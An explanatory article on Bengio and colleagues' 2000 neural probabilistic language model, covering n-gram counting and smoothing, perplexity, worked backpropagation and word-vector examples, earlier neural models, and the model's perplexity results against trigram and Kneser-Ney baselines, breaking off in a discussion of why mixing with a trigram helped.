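# Bengio's neural language model of 2000 and why neural networks of that era did not yet show striking language ability

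## Predicting the next word by counting

A language model is a program that gives a probability to each possible next word of a text. After "she poured the tea into a", a good one puts most of its probability on words like "cup" and "mug", and hardly any on "of". Today's large language models get most of their training on this task. In 2000, *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, by Yoshua Bengio, Réjean Ducharme and Pascal Vincent, described a neural network trained on the same task. The network could do nothing that would have impressed a person outside the field. But it predicted somewhat better than the standard method of the time, which was counting, and that small gain was a success.

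*N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a textbook chapter, traces the idea to the mathematician Andrei Markov. In 1913 he sorted 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* into vowels and consonants and worked out how the previous one or two letters changed the chance that the next was a vowel. Claude Shannon applied the method to English words in 1948. From 1956 Noam Chomsky argued that models of this type could never fully account for human grammar, and many linguists then ignored statistical work for decades. Engineers revived the method in the 1970s, when Fred Jelinek's group at IBM and James Baker at Carnegie Mellon University independently built word counts into speech recognisers.

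### From whole sentences to next words

A program that predicts next words can also score whole sentences, because of an identity in probability theory, the chain rule:

P(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The probability of "dogs bark loudly" is exactly the probability that a sentence opens with "dogs", times the probability of "bark" after "dogs", times the probability of "loudly" after "dogs bark".

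The approximation comes when someone has to estimate the factors. Most long stretches of text occur once in the history of the language, so nobody can count what usually follows them. An n-gram model gets round this by ignoring everything except the last few words. A trigram model keeps two of them, and Chen and Goodman (1998), in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, gave three as the largest n in wide use. The estimate is then a ratio of two counts:

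P(w | u v) = (times "u v w" occurs) / (times "u v" occurs)

Take a corpus of four sentences:

- the dog chased the cat
- the dog chased the ball
- the girl chased the dog
- a cat watched the girl

We put two start markers before each sentence, so that the first word has a context too, and an end marker after it, which the model predicts like a word. The model can then score "the girl chased the ball", which is not in the corpus. Three of the four sentences open with "the" (3/4). "Girl" follows an opening "the" one time in three (1/3). "The girl" occurs twice, once before "chased" (1/2). "Girl chased" is always followed by "the" (1). "Chased the" occurs three times, once before "ball" (1/3). The sentence always ends after "the ball" (1). The product is 3/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/24, or about 0.04. So a trigram model can handle some new sentences, those it can assemble from overlapping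 pieces of old ones.

"The dog chased the girl" is just as ordinary, but "chased the girl" never occurs in the corpus, so one factor is zero and the whole product is zero.

### Filling in the zeros

A bigger corpus helps less than one might hope. In *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling*, Rosenfeld (2000) reported that a third of the trigrams in new newspaper articles did not appear in 38 million words of text from the same newspaper. Shakespeare's collected works use about 29,000 different words, which could form some 25 trillion trigrams, but contain fewer than 900,000 words in total.

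Smoothing fixes this by taking a little probability from the sequences that occurred and giving it to those that did not. The crudest method, adding one to every count, moves far too much probability. In a small corpus of restaurant queries that Jurafsky and Martin use, it lowers the probability of "to" after "want" from 0.66 to 0.26. It also treats all unseen sequences alike. Chen and Goodman give the example of "burnish the" and "burnish thou". If neither has occurred, adding one makes them equally likely, even though "the" is a much more common word than "thou".

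Interpolation uses that kind of knowledge. It mixes the trigram estimate with the bigram estimate, which keeps only one word of context, and the unigram estimate, which is just the word's overall frequency. Here are the candidates after "chased the" in the four-sentence corpus, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 picked for illustration:

| Next word | Trigram | Bigram | Unigram | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
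| dog | 1/3 | 3/7 | 3/24 | 0.341 |
| cat | 1/3 | 1/7 | 2/24 | 0.251 |
| ball | 1/3 | 1/7 | 1/24 | 0.247 |
| girl | 0 | 2/7 | 2/24 | 0.094 |

"Girl" now has a probability of about 9%, taken mostly from the words that did occur after "chased the". "Ball", for example, falls from 0.333 to 0.247. The remaining 0.067 goes to the other words and the end marker. In practice people tune the weights instead of picking them by hand. Jelinek-Mercer smoothing, Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer's version of 1980, does this on text kept out of the counting. The text must be separate because every trigram in the counted text has occurred at least once, so tuning there would put all the weight on the trigram. The weights can also depend on the context, favoring the trigram when its first two words have occurred thousands of times.

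Back-off, the stricter alternative, uses the trigram estimate wherever the trigram has occurred and turns to the bigram only where it has not. It must first reduce the counts of the trigrams that have occurred, so that some probability is left for those that have not. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Kneser-Ney Smoothing*, describe an experiment by Kenneth Church and William Gale that measured how large such a reduction should be. Church and Gale counted word pairs in 22 million words of newswire and then looked up the same pairs in another 22 million. Pairs with a count of 4 in the first half averaged 3.23 in the second, and pairs with a count of 9 averaged 8.26. Subtracting about 0.75 from the first count comes close to the second-half average for every count from 2 to 9.

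Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney addressed a flaw in plain back-off in 1995. Because "Francisco" is a frequent word, plain back-off rates it highly after any unfamiliar word, even though it rarely follows anything but "San". Kneser-Ney smoothing replaces a word's overall frequency with the number of different words it has followed. In the toy corpus, "cat" and "girl" each occur twice, but "cat" has followed both "the" and "a" while "girl" has followed only "the", so "cat" gets twice the weight in a new context. Chen and Goodman compared the main methods across corpora and corpus sizes, and their own variant of Kneser-Ney performed best every time.

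When the data contain too few examples of a longer word sequence, these methods use less context. "Girl" got its 9% because it often follows "the", regardless of the verb. The tables also don't record which words are similar, so a thousand sentences about dogs don't change the counts for "puppy". Bengio and colleagues named the short context and the missing similarity as the two obvious flaws of the approach, but conceded that it had been very hard to beat.

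### Perplexity and bits per word

To compare two models, researchers run both on a test text that neither has trained on and check which one gave it the higher probability. Longer texts always have lower probabilities, so the score averages over the N predictions:

perplexity = P(test text)^(−1/N)

The toy model gave "the girl chased the ball" a probability of 1/24 over six predictions (five words and the end marker). Its perplexity on this sentence is therefore 24^(1/6), or about 1.7. This is equivalent to an average choice among fewer than two equally likely words, as expected for a model trained on only four sentences about dogs and balls. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 100 words has a perplexity of 100. If a model gives even one word in the text a probability of zero, its perplexity is infinite, which is another reason smoothing is necessary.

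Bits per word is the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity. It equals the average number of binary digits per word that an ideal compression program would need if it used the model's probabilities. For the toy sentence, it is log₂(24)/6, or about 0.76. Halving the perplexity lowers bits per word by one. Cutting the perplexity by 13% lowers it by about 0.2, according to a conversion table in Goodman's *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (2001).

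Real text is much less predictable. Jurafsky and Martin trained models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million. The unigram model had a perplexity of 962, the bigram model 170 and the trigram model 109, or 9.9, 7.4 and 6.8 bits per word. The first word of context therefore reduced perplexity much more than the second. Goodman tested models up to 20-grams and found that the gains had levelled off by five to seven words.

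Comparing two models by perplexity is fair only if both use the same test text and vocabulary. A model with a perplexity of 50 on parliamentary speeches may well be worse than one with 250 on a mixture of novels and newspapers. Rosenfeld's rule of thumb in 2000 was that a 5% reduction in perplexity usually makes no practical difference, 10% to 20% is noteworthy, and 30% or more over a good baseline is significant and rare.

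### What the predictions were for

Around 2000, a language model was used to rank candidates produced by another component of a system, so a "practical difference" meant a difference in that ranking. Hardly anyone wanted a language model to write or answer questions.

Speech recognition was the main case. Given a sound recording A, the recogniser looks for the sentence s that makes this product largest:

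P(A | s) × P(s)

The first factor comes from an acoustic model and measures how well the sentence fits the sound. The second comes from the language model and measures how likely someone is to say that sentence. O'Connor's teaching example in *N-Gram Language Models* (2024) is the pair "I saw a van" and "eyes awe of an", which sound nearly alike, so only the second factor separates them. Statistical translation worked in much the same way, with a translation model in place of the acoustic one, and so did spelling correction and handwriting recognition. Rosenfeld wrote that virtually all commercial speech recognition products used some form of n-gram.

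In speech recognition, even a large improvement in prediction reduced mistakes only slightly. Goodman combined refinements that cut perplexity on a large news corpus by 38%, far beyond Rosenfeld's threshold for "significant", but the recogniser's word error rate fell by only 8.9%, a change a user might not have noticed.

One can generate text from an n-gram model by repeatedly drawing a word at random according to the model's probabilities and appending it. A trigram model bases each word on only the previous two, which is too little context to keep a sentence coherent. Jurafsky and Martin's *Wall Street Journal* trigram model produced a sentence that begins "They also point to ninety nine point six billion dollars from two hundred" and goes on to mention Mexico and Brazil. Every three-word stretch is plausible, but the sentence as a whole is meaningless. A model with longer n-grams, trained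 on a small corpus, can instead copy its training text. Jurafsky and Martin's 4-gram model of Shakespeare produced "It cannot be but so", a fragment of a line from *King John*.

Rosenfeld did not expect more text to fix this. He cited an informal IBM estimate that bigram models stop improving after several hundred million words and trigram models after a few billion, and noted that researchers in some domains already had that much. He complained that n-gram models made no use of the fact that their data were language; the words could have been arbitrary symbols. People easily beat the models when experimenters asked them to guess or correct words, apparently by drawing on grammar, common sense and knowledge of the subject. Prediction could therefore still improve a lot, but the field lacked a method for improving it. Rosenfeld hoped to do so by building linguistic knowledge into the models.

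### A neural network in outline

A neural network can also use the context to assign a probability to each possible next word. Instead of a table of counts, it has a formula with many parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts.

The inputs are a list of numbers, x₁, x₂ and so on, that stand for the context. The network passes them to a hidden layer, a row of units that each compute one number. A unit multiplies every input by a weight of its own, adds up the results together with a constant (its bias), and squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1 with a curve called the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh:

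hⱼ = tanh(dⱼ + Hⱼ₁x₁ + Hⱼ₂x₂ + …)

Winn (2016), in *A Neuro Probabilistic Language Model*, compares the effect to an on-off response, which is where the likeness to a nerve cell comes from. Without the curve, each layer would only compute weighted sums, and the hidden layer would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is also a weighted sum.

The output layer then computes a score yₖ for every word k in the vocabulary by adding a bias to a weighted sum of the hidden units' values. These scores can be negative and need not add up to 1. The softmax formula turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

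P(k) = e^(yₖ) / (e^(y₁) + e^(y₂) + …)

With a vocabulary of three words and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the powers of e are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. No probability is zero, so the network does not need smoothing to avoid zeros. But to get the probability of one word, it must compute a score for every word in the vocabulary, while an n-gram model only looks up a few counts.

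The parameters start out as small random numbers. Training goes through the corpus and, at each word, nudges all of them in the direction that would have made that word more probable. The longer journal version of the 2000 paper, by Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, writes the step like this:

θ ← θ + ε × ∂ log P(correct word) / ∂θ

Here θ is any parameter. The fraction is the gradient, the rate at which the logarithm of the probability changes as θ changes. The learning rate, ε, is a small number that sets the size of the step. Most people call this procedure gradient descent, because raising the log-probability is the same as lowering its negative, the error.

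The gradient for each score is one minus the probability for the correct word, and minus the probability for every other word. If the second of the three words above was correct, the gradients are −0.665, +0.755 and −0.090. With a learning rate of 0.1, and changing only the output biases, the scores become about 1.93, 1.08 and −0.01, and the probability of the correct word rises from 0.245 to 0.271. Training repeats this for millions of words, usually over several epochs (complete passes through the text).

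Gradients for the weights further back are harder to compute, since a hidden unit affects the error only through all the scores it feeds. Backpropagation computes them by working backward from the scores. If eₖ is the gradient at score k, the gradient for the weight from hidden unit j to score k is eₖ × hⱼ. To get the gradient for hidden unit j, one multiplies each eₖ by the weight connecting the unit to score k, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by the slope of the tanh curve at the unit's input. Multiplying that number by xᵢ gives the gradient for the weight from input i to the hidden unit. This procedure applies the chain rule of calculus, which is unrelated to the chain rule used earlier for sentences. One backward sweep yields the gradients of all the parameters with roughly as much computation as another forward pass or two, whereas testing each parameter separately would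 take millions of forward passes, one per parameter, at every word of the corpus.

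## How the 2000 model computes a prediction

A neural network takes numbers as inputs, and the main idea of the 2000 model is how it turns words into numbers. Bengio and colleagues presented this as an answer to the curse of dimensionality, which means that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of things combined. Their example was a table with a probability for every sequence of ten words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the table needs 100,000¹⁰, or 10⁵⁰, entries, and any corpus could fill only a tiny fraction of them.

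The problem is milder for physical measurements, because a model can assume that what holds at 20.0 degrees nearly holds at 20.1. Words have no such order. A word's place in the dictionary is unrelated to how it is used, and changing one word can make an ordinary sentence absurd. Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2003 that if the distance between two sentences is the number of places where their words differ, then with a large vocabulary most sentences are almost as far apart as they can be.

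"A Neural Probabilistic Language Model" gives the example sentences "The cat is walking in the bedroom" and "A dog was running in a room". Anyone who finds the first ordinary will find the second ordinary too. But the sentences share only the word "in", so a trigram model that has counted the word sequences in the first has learned almost nothing about the second.

### Word vectors

The 2000 model gives every word in its vocabulary a word vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors in the experiments had 30 to 100 numbers each. Words with similar vectors have similar effects on the prediction.

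Grosse uses two tables in the course notes *Lecture 7* to show why this helps. The first has columns for academic, politics, plural, person and building. "Students" gets a 1 for academic, plural and person, and "colleges" gets a 1 for academic, plural and building. The second lists how each attribute changes the chances of possible next words, with "plural" raising the chance of "are". Examples of "students are" in the corpus therefore change the entry for plural, which also improves the predictions after "colleges".

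In the 2000 model, the numbers in the table start out random, between −0.01 and 0.01, and training adjusts them together with all the other parameters. A column need not stand for anything a person could name. Bengio and colleagues also tried starting from vectors computed from word counts, but this made hardly any difference to the result.

The rest of the model is a smooth formula, so a small change in a vector changes the probabilities only slightly. Suppose the vectors are close within each of the pairs "cat" and "dog", "the" and "a", "is" and "was", "walking" and "running", and "bedroom" and "room". Training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" then also raises the probability of every sentence made by replacing any of its words with the other word in the pair. Six of the seven words can be replaced, which gives 2⁶ = 64 sentences, including the original, and the corpus needs to contain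 only one of them. This number grows exponentially with the length of the sentence, as does the number of possible sentences, so Bengio and colleagues wrote of fighting the curse of dimensionality "with its own weapons".

### The steps of the calculation

The program first looks up each context word's vector in a table, C, which has one row per word. All positions use the same table, so "cat" has the same vector whether it is the last word or the fifth from last. Grosse notes that the look-up is a simple network layer. If a word is written as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in that word's place and zeros everywhere else, multiplying that vector by the table gives the word's row. Backpropagation can therefore adjust the table like any other set of weights.

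The program then joins the vectors end to end, with the most recent word first, into one long list x. Five context words with 100 numbers each make a list of 500. Word order still matters, because each position has its own section of x, with its own weights in the next layer.

From x, the network computes the scores of all the words in the vocabulary:

y = b + Wx + U tanh(d + Hx)

Most of this is the hidden layer and output layer from before, in compact notation. H and U are grids of weights into and out of the hidden units, and d and b are the hidden and output biases. The new term, Wx, adds direct connections from the word vectors to the scores, bypassing the hidden layer. Through these connections, each context word raises or lowers a score independently of the others, so effects that depend on a combination of words have to go through the hidden units. The direct connections are optional,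 and the experiments of 2003 did not settle whether they help. Finally, softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

### A five-word example

Take a vocabulary of "the", "cat", "dog", "sleeps" and "eats", a context of two words, vectors of two numbers and two hidden units. To keep the sums short, all biases are zero and there are no direct connections. Suppose the corpus so far has had many sentences about dogs that sleep and eat, but hardly any about cats. The vectors might then be:

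- the: (1, 0)
- dog: (0, 1)
- cat: (0.2, 0.1), still close to its random start

"Sleeps" and "eats" have vectors too, but this calculation does not need them. The first hidden unit has the weights (−1, 1, 0.5, 0) and the second (1, −1, 0.5, 0). For the context "the cat", x is (0.2, 0.1, 1, 0), and the hidden units come to:

h₁ = tanh(−0.2 + 0.1 + 0.5) = tanh(0.4) = 0.380

h₂ = tanh(0.2 − 0.1 + 0.5) = tanh(0.6) = 0.537

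Each possible next word has two output weights, one for each hidden unit. The weights for "sleeps" are 2 and −1, so its score is 2 × 0.380 − 0.537 = 0.223. The table gives the scores of all five words after "the cat" and the probabilities softmax computes from them. The last two columns show the probabilities after "the cat" once training has moved the vector for "cat", and the probabilities after "the dog".

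| Next word | Output weights | Score | After "the cat" | After "the cat", new vector | After "the dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | −1, −1 | −0.917 | 0.083 | 0.064 | 0.043 |
| cat | −1, 1 | 0.157 | 0.242 | 0.084 | 0.017 |
| dog | −1, 1 | 0.157 | 0.242 | 0.084 | 0.017 |
| sleeps | 2, −1 | 0.223 | 0.258 | 0.512 | 0.657 |
| eats | 1, −1 | −0.157 | 0.176 | 0.256 | 0.266 |

The network gives a verb a much higher probability than other words after "the dog", but its probabilities are almost even after "the cat", where "dog" is nearly as likely as "sleeps".

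Suppose the sentence "the cat sleeps" comes up in training. The gradient for the score of "sleeps" is 1 − 0.258 = 0.742, and the gradients for the other four scores, in the order of the table, are −0.083, −0.242, −0.242 and −0.176. Multiplying these five gradients by the output weights and adding the results gives 1.873 for the first hidden unit and −0.966 for the second. Multiplying these by the slopes of the tanh curve, 0.856 and 0.712, gives 1.603 and −0.688. The first number in the vector for "cat" enters the hidden units with the weights −1 and 1, so its gradient is −1.603 − 0.688, or about −2.29. The gradient for the second number is about +2.29. With a learning rate of 0.1, the vector moves from (0.2, 0.1) to about (−0.03, 0.33), and its distance from the vector for "dog" shrinks from 0.92 to 0.67.

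Changing only the vector for "cat" raises the probability of "sleeps" after "the cat" from 0.258 to 0.512. The probability of "eats" also rises, from 0.176 to 0.256, although the corpus has no sentence in which a cat eats. This happens because the network had already learned that "eats" is likely after "dog", and the vector for "cat" is now closer to the one for "dog". A full training step would also change the vector for "the" and all the weights and biases, giving probabilities of 0.62 for "sleeps" and 0.24 for "eats", both higher than before the step.

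Words that occur before the same words receive similar updates, so the vectors for "cat" and "dog" tend to end up close together even though neither starts in a useful position. In the real model each update was much smaller, because the learning rate started at about 0.001. Each training step changes the vectors of only the words in the current context, so a rare word's vector seldom changes.

Each word has only one vector, so "bank" has the same vector whether it means the side of a river or a financial institution. Training produces a compromise between the two meanings. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2003 that the model probably handled such words poorly, and they were working on a version with several vectors per word.

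### Counting the parameters

Bengio and colleagues trained the largest network in the 2003 paper on Associated Press news. It had a vocabulary of 17,964 words, used five words of context, represented each word with 100 numbers and had 60 hidden units.

| Part | Contents | Size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | word vectors | 17,964 × 100 | 1,796,400 |
| W | direct connections from x to the scores | 17,964 × 500 | 8,982,000 |
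| U | weights from the hidden units to the scores | 17,964 × 60 | 1,077,840 |
| b | output biases | 17,964 | 17,964 |
| H | weights from x to the hidden units | 60 × 500 | 30,000 |
| d | hidden biases | 60 | 60 |
| Total | | | 11,904,264 |

For the general formula, write |V| for the size of the vocabulary, m for the numbers per word, h for the hidden units and n − 1 for the words of context. The six parts, in the order of the table, add up to:

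|V|m + |V|(n−1)m + |V|h + |V| + h(n−1)m + h

The first two terms together make |V|nm, which leaves:

|V|(1 + nm + h) + h(1 + (n−1)m)

With |V| = 17,964, n = 6, m = 100 and h = 60, the network has 17,964 × 661 + 60 × 501, or about 11.9 million, parameters. At eight bytes per parameter, it takes up 95 megabytes, which agrees with Bengio and colleagues' figure of "almost 100 megabytes" for their largest network.

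Three quarters of the parameters are in the optional direct connections. The hidden layer, the only part that can respond to combinations of context words, has 60 units and about 30,000 incoming parameters. The number of nearly all other parameters grows with the size of the vocabulary, which is also why the output layer took almost all the computing time.

The network grows slowly as the context gets longer. A sixth context word would add 1.8 million parameters, or 6,000 in a version without direct connections, while a complete table of probabilities would become 17,964 times larger. In practice, n-gram models avoid the complete table by storing only the sequences that occur. Grosse notes that a longer context may need more hidden units, which would make the network grow faster.

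In the 2000 paper, n is the number of context words, but in the 2003 paper it also counts the word to be predicted, as in "trigram". A network with five words of context therefore has n = 5 in the first paper and n = 6 in the second. The formula above follows the 2003 usage.

### The direct and the cycling design

In 2000 Bengio and colleagues called this network the direct architecture because one run produces the scores of all the words. It uses the word vectors only for the context. As a candidate for the next word, "dog" has separate weights in W and U that are not tied to its vector. In the five-word example, "cat" and "dog" are assumed to have the same output weights, but a real network has to learn these weights separately for each word. So when a word is rare in the corpus, its similarity to a common word does little to help the network predict it.

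Their alternative, the cycling architecture, also takes the candidate word's vector as input. To predict the word after "the cat", the program enters the vectors for "the", "cat" and "sleeps" and gets a single number, the score for "sleeps". It then runs the network again with "eats" in place of "sleeps", and so on through the whole vocabulary. These repeated runs give the architecture its name. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities.

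The 2003 paper returned to this design in a slightly different form. There the network computes an "energy" E, which is low when a sequence of words is likely:

E = v · tanh(d + Hx) + the biases of the words

P(candidate) = e^(−E) / (the sum of e^(−E) over all candidates)

Here x includes the candidate's vector, and v is a list of weights, one per hidden unit. This version doesn't have the large output grids W and U, so with the same sizes as the Associated Press network, it would need only about 1.85 million parameters, nearly all of them in the word vectors.

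If a word outside the vocabulary follows "the dog", the program can give it an average of the existing vectors, weighted by each word's predicted probability in that position. In the five-word example, this would mostly be a blend of "sleeps" and "eats". Either design can then use the new word as context, but only the cycling design can also give it a probability. The direct design still predicted slightly better in 2000, and the main results in both papers come from it.

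### What earlier networks had already done

Nearly every component of the model existed before 2000. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network on two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to produce the right relatives. It received each of the 24 people as a one-hot vector, which contains no information about who resembles whom, and passed that vector through a layer of six units. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees, for 1,500 passes. After training, one of the six units separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation and a third encoded the branch of the family, although the input vectors encoded none of these. The network got all four of the remaining facts right in one run and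 three of them right in another.

The six numbers for each person are effectively a word vector. However, four test facts are weak evidence of generalization, and family relationships are much more regular than newspaper text.

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in 10,000 sentences of two or three words, which a program generated from a vocabulary of 29 words. The network took one word at a time, and its hidden units also received their own previous values, as a memory of earlier words. After training, Elman averaged the hidden values for each word and grouped the averages by similarity. The groups separated nouns from verbs, and living things from objects. When Elman replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", without further training, "zog" appeared in the same place in the grouping as "man" had.

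These groups are less conclusive than they look. Words of the same class occur in similar contexts, so averaging over contexts could produce such groups even in an untrained network, a warning Elman credits to Tony Plate. The outputs were also not true probabilities, because nothing made them sum to one. Elman did not compare the network with an n-gram model.

Elman's network was ahead of the 2000 model in one respect, because it did not need a fixed window of inputs. Elman objected to such windows because they limit how long a pattern can be and make the same pattern look different when it moves by one place. Both objections apply to the 2000 model. It uses the same vector for "cat" in every position but has separate weights for each position, so it must learn the effect of "cat" two words back separately from its effect one word back. Bengio and colleagues listed recurrent networks among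 their ideas for future work.

The closest forerunner of the table C is the system in Miikkulainen and Dyer's *Natural Language Processing with Modular Neural Networks and Distributed Lexicon* (1991). Several networks shared a central lexicon of word vectors and adjusted the vectors while learning their separate tasks. Miikkulainen explained the mechanism in *A PDP Architecture for Processing Sentences with Relative Clauses*. Backpropagation normally ends at the first layer of weights, but here it continued to the inputs themselves, and the program wrote the corrected vectors back into the lexicon. The same operation moved "cat" in the five-word example.

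The networks had a different task, though, which was to work out who did what to whom in sentences like "The woman, who helped the girl, blamed the man". Miikkulainen trained them on all 388 such sentences that the templates generated, so the experiment did not test generalization. Miikkulainen also had to restrict which nouns could go with which verbs, partly because words with exactly the same uses would have ended up with the same vector.

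Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on text compression, published in a journal in 1996, estimated probabilities on real text. In a conference version, *Predictive Coding with Neural Nets*, Schmidhuber and Heil trained a network on 40 German newspaper articles to predict each character from the previous five. A standard coding method then gave short codes to likely characters and long codes to unlikely ones. This shrank new articles from the same newspaper to 37% of their original size, compared with 44% for the common program gzip, but the method was about a thousand times slower than the standard programs.

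Schmidhuber and Heil also argued that tables would be too large. With 80 possible characters, a complete table would need 80⁶ entries, about 262 billion, while their network had roughly 207,000 parameters. But the network had no shared vectors. Each character entered as a one-hot vector, with separate weights for each of the five positions. This is manageable with 80 characters but would need far more weights with 17,964 words.

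Xu and Rudnicky independently proposed neural language models in *Can Artificial Neural Networks Learn Language Models?* (2000) and reported better performance than standard statistical methods. But their networks took only one word as input and had no hidden units, so they could capture little more than a bigram model does, as Bengio and colleagues noted in 2003.

The 2000 model was new mainly in how it combined existing ideas and in its scale. One network learned the word vectors and the next-word probabilities together, from up to 32 million words of real text, with vocabularies of 16,000 to 31,000 words. Bengio and colleagues compared it with a smoothed trigram model. They did not claim the individual ideas as their own. They described their contribution as taking neural language modeling to a large scale and learning the statistics of word sequences instead of the roles of words in a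 sentence. Earlier attempts had drawn little attention. According to *A Study on Neural Network Language Modeling*, a 2017 survey, researchers became interested in neural language models only after the 2003 paper.

### What current models keep

Current large language models still start by looking up a learned vector for each token, and most still end with a softmax over the whole vocabulary. Initial training raises the log-probability of the correct next token, with backpropagation adjusting the vectors and all the other weights together. Tokens are now usually pieces of words, and in 2000 Bengio and colleagues suggested exploring units smaller than words. Many models also use one table of vectors for both the context and the candidates, as the cycling design did. Grosse classes the direct connections of W as skip connections, which let information bypass a layer and which transformers have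 around every layer.

The part between the look-up and the softmax has changed most. The 2000 model joins a handful of vectors end to end and passes them through one small hidden layer. A Transformer has dozens of layers and can draw on thousands of earlier tokens. Each layer recomputes every token's vector using the tokens before it. "Bank" still has a single entry in the look-up table, but after a few layers its vector in "the river bank" differs from its vector in "the savings bank".

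## What the model scored and what it was never asked to do

In 2000, Bengio and colleagues tested the model on two corpora. The smaller was the Brown corpus, 1.2 million words from a wide variety of English texts and books. They trained the model on the first 800,000 words, used the next 200,000 to choose among versions of the network, and tested it on the remaining 181,041. The larger was the French version of Hansard, the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, with 32 million words for training and 1.2 million for the final test.

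Bengio and his colleagues first shrank both vocabularies by replacing all rare words with a single token, so neither the network nor its competitor had to tell two rare words apart. Words counted as rare if they occurred three times or fewer in Brown, and in Hansard the cutoff was ten. This reduced the vocabulary from 47,578 to 16,383 in Brown and from 106,936 to 30,959 in Hansard.

The baseline was an interpolated trigram model whose weights depended on how often the two context words had occurred together. Its perplexity was 348 on Brown, against 258 for the best neural system, and 54.1 on Hansard, against 44.8. (Another passage gives 45.1 for a mixture on Hansard, a negligible difference.) The Hansard network was larger than the Brown network, with 120 hidden units instead of 40 and eight words of context instead of five.

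Bengio and colleagues described the trigram model as 35% worse on Brown and 21% worse on Hansard. Rosenfeld's rule of thumb uses the reduction from the trigram model's score, which was 26% on Brown and 17% on Hansard. Both gains are at least noteworthy by that rule, but neither reaches the 30% that Rosenfeld called significant and rare.

### Stronger competitors in 2003

Some count-based models were better than an interpolated trigram, so Bengio and colleagues added Kneser-Ney models of up to five words to the comparison in the journal version.

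They also added class-based models, which sort words into groups and use counts for the groups. In Goodman's example, a model that has counted "party on Monday" and "party on Wednesday" can give a higher probability to "party on Tuesday". Such models already capture a crude form of the similarity that word vectors provide. The best class-based model on the Brown corpus used 500 classes.

The 2003 paper used Associated Press (AP) news from 1995 and 1996 instead of Hansard, with 14 million words for training. The table gives the perplexities from both papers.

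| Test | Training words | Best neural system | Interpolated trigram | Best n-gram model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, 2000 | 0.8 million | 258 | 348 | not tested |
| Hansard, 2000 | 32 million | 44.8 | 54.1 | not tested |
| Brown, 2003 | 0.8 million | 252 | 336 | 312 |
| AP News, 2003 | 14 million | 109 | 132 | 117 |

Against the best n-gram models, the reduction in perplexity was 19% on Brown and only 7% on AP News. In bits per word:

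Brown: log₂(312/252) = 0.31

AP News: log₂(117/109) = 0.10

A model with a perplexity of 117 typically gives the actual next word a probability of 1/117, or 0.85%. The neural system raised this to 0.92%. By Rosenfeld's rule, that gain is barely above the level that makes no practical difference.

Most of the shrinkage came from the better competitors. Against the old interpolated trigram, the neural system's lead in 2003 was 25% on Brown and 17% on AP News, nearly the same as its leads in 2000 on Brown and Hansard. The size of the corpus also seems to matter, since the lead was smaller on both large corpora. Goodman saw the same pattern without neural networks when he combined many refinements to a trigram model, which cut perplexity by 50% with 100,000 words of training text but by 41% with 284 million. As the corpus grows, the tables contain more of the sequences needed for prediction,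 which leaves less for other methods to add.

### Where the gain came from

In 2000 Bengio and colleagues also varied one part of the system at a time, using the Brown corpus. The word vectors made the largest difference. In one test they computed the vectors in advance by counting how often each word occurred in each of about 9,000 frequent contexts and compressing the counts into 30 numbers per word. When they kept these vectors fixed and trained only the rest of the network, perplexity was 345.8, hardly better than the trigram model's 348. When they trained the vectors too, perplexity was 265.

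On the Brown corpus, nearly the whole advantage depended on learning the vectors and the predictions together. Backpropagation adjusts the vectors to improve prediction of the next word, while vectors that summarize counts may not preserve the distinctions that matter most for that task. The experiment tested only one kind of precomputed vector, and a better kind might have done well.

More context helped less than one might expect. With the cycling design, perplexity fell as follows:

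| Words of context | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 302 |
| 3 | 291 |
| 5 | 281 |
| 8 | 279 |

With only one word of context, the network beat the trigram model, which uses two. It already achieved about two thirds of the total improvement, from 348 to 279, so that part can't have come from a longer context. Presumably it came from generalizing across similar words. Going from five words of context to eight gained less than 1%, which gave researchers little reason to try fifty.

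Still, the network gained more from extra context than the tables did. In the 2003 tests on the Brown corpus, increasing the context from two words to four lowered one network's perplexity from 293 to 279, while the Kneser-Ney model's fell only from 323 to 321.

The evidence on hidden units is less consistent. In 2000, a network without hidden units, in which each context word affects the scores independently, had a perplexity of 275. Ten hidden units lowered this to 267 and forty to 265, but eighty did not lower it further. In 2003, fifty hidden units lowered perplexity much more, from 310 to 268. The 2003 networks had longer word vectors and one fewer word of context, but it is not clear why the effect was so much larger.

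### Why mixing with a trigram helped

All the neural scores in the first table come from mixtures, which take a weighted average of the probabilities from the network and the interpolated trigram model. On the Brown corpus in 2000, the network alone had a perplexity of 265 and the mixture 258. In 2003, the network in the best mixture had a perplexity of 276 alone and 252 when mixed. Mixing helped even though the trigram model was much worse than the network, at 336.

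Averaging with a worse model can help when the two models do badly on different words. Suppose the test text contains the phrase "United States", and the trigram model gives "States" a probability of 0.9. A later word appears in a sequence that the trigram model has never counted, so it gives that word only 0.001. The network gives the two words 0.1 and 0.05. Over both words, the trigram model has a perplexity of 33 and the network 14. Averaging the probabilities with equal weights gives 0.5 and 0.0255, and a perplexity of 9.

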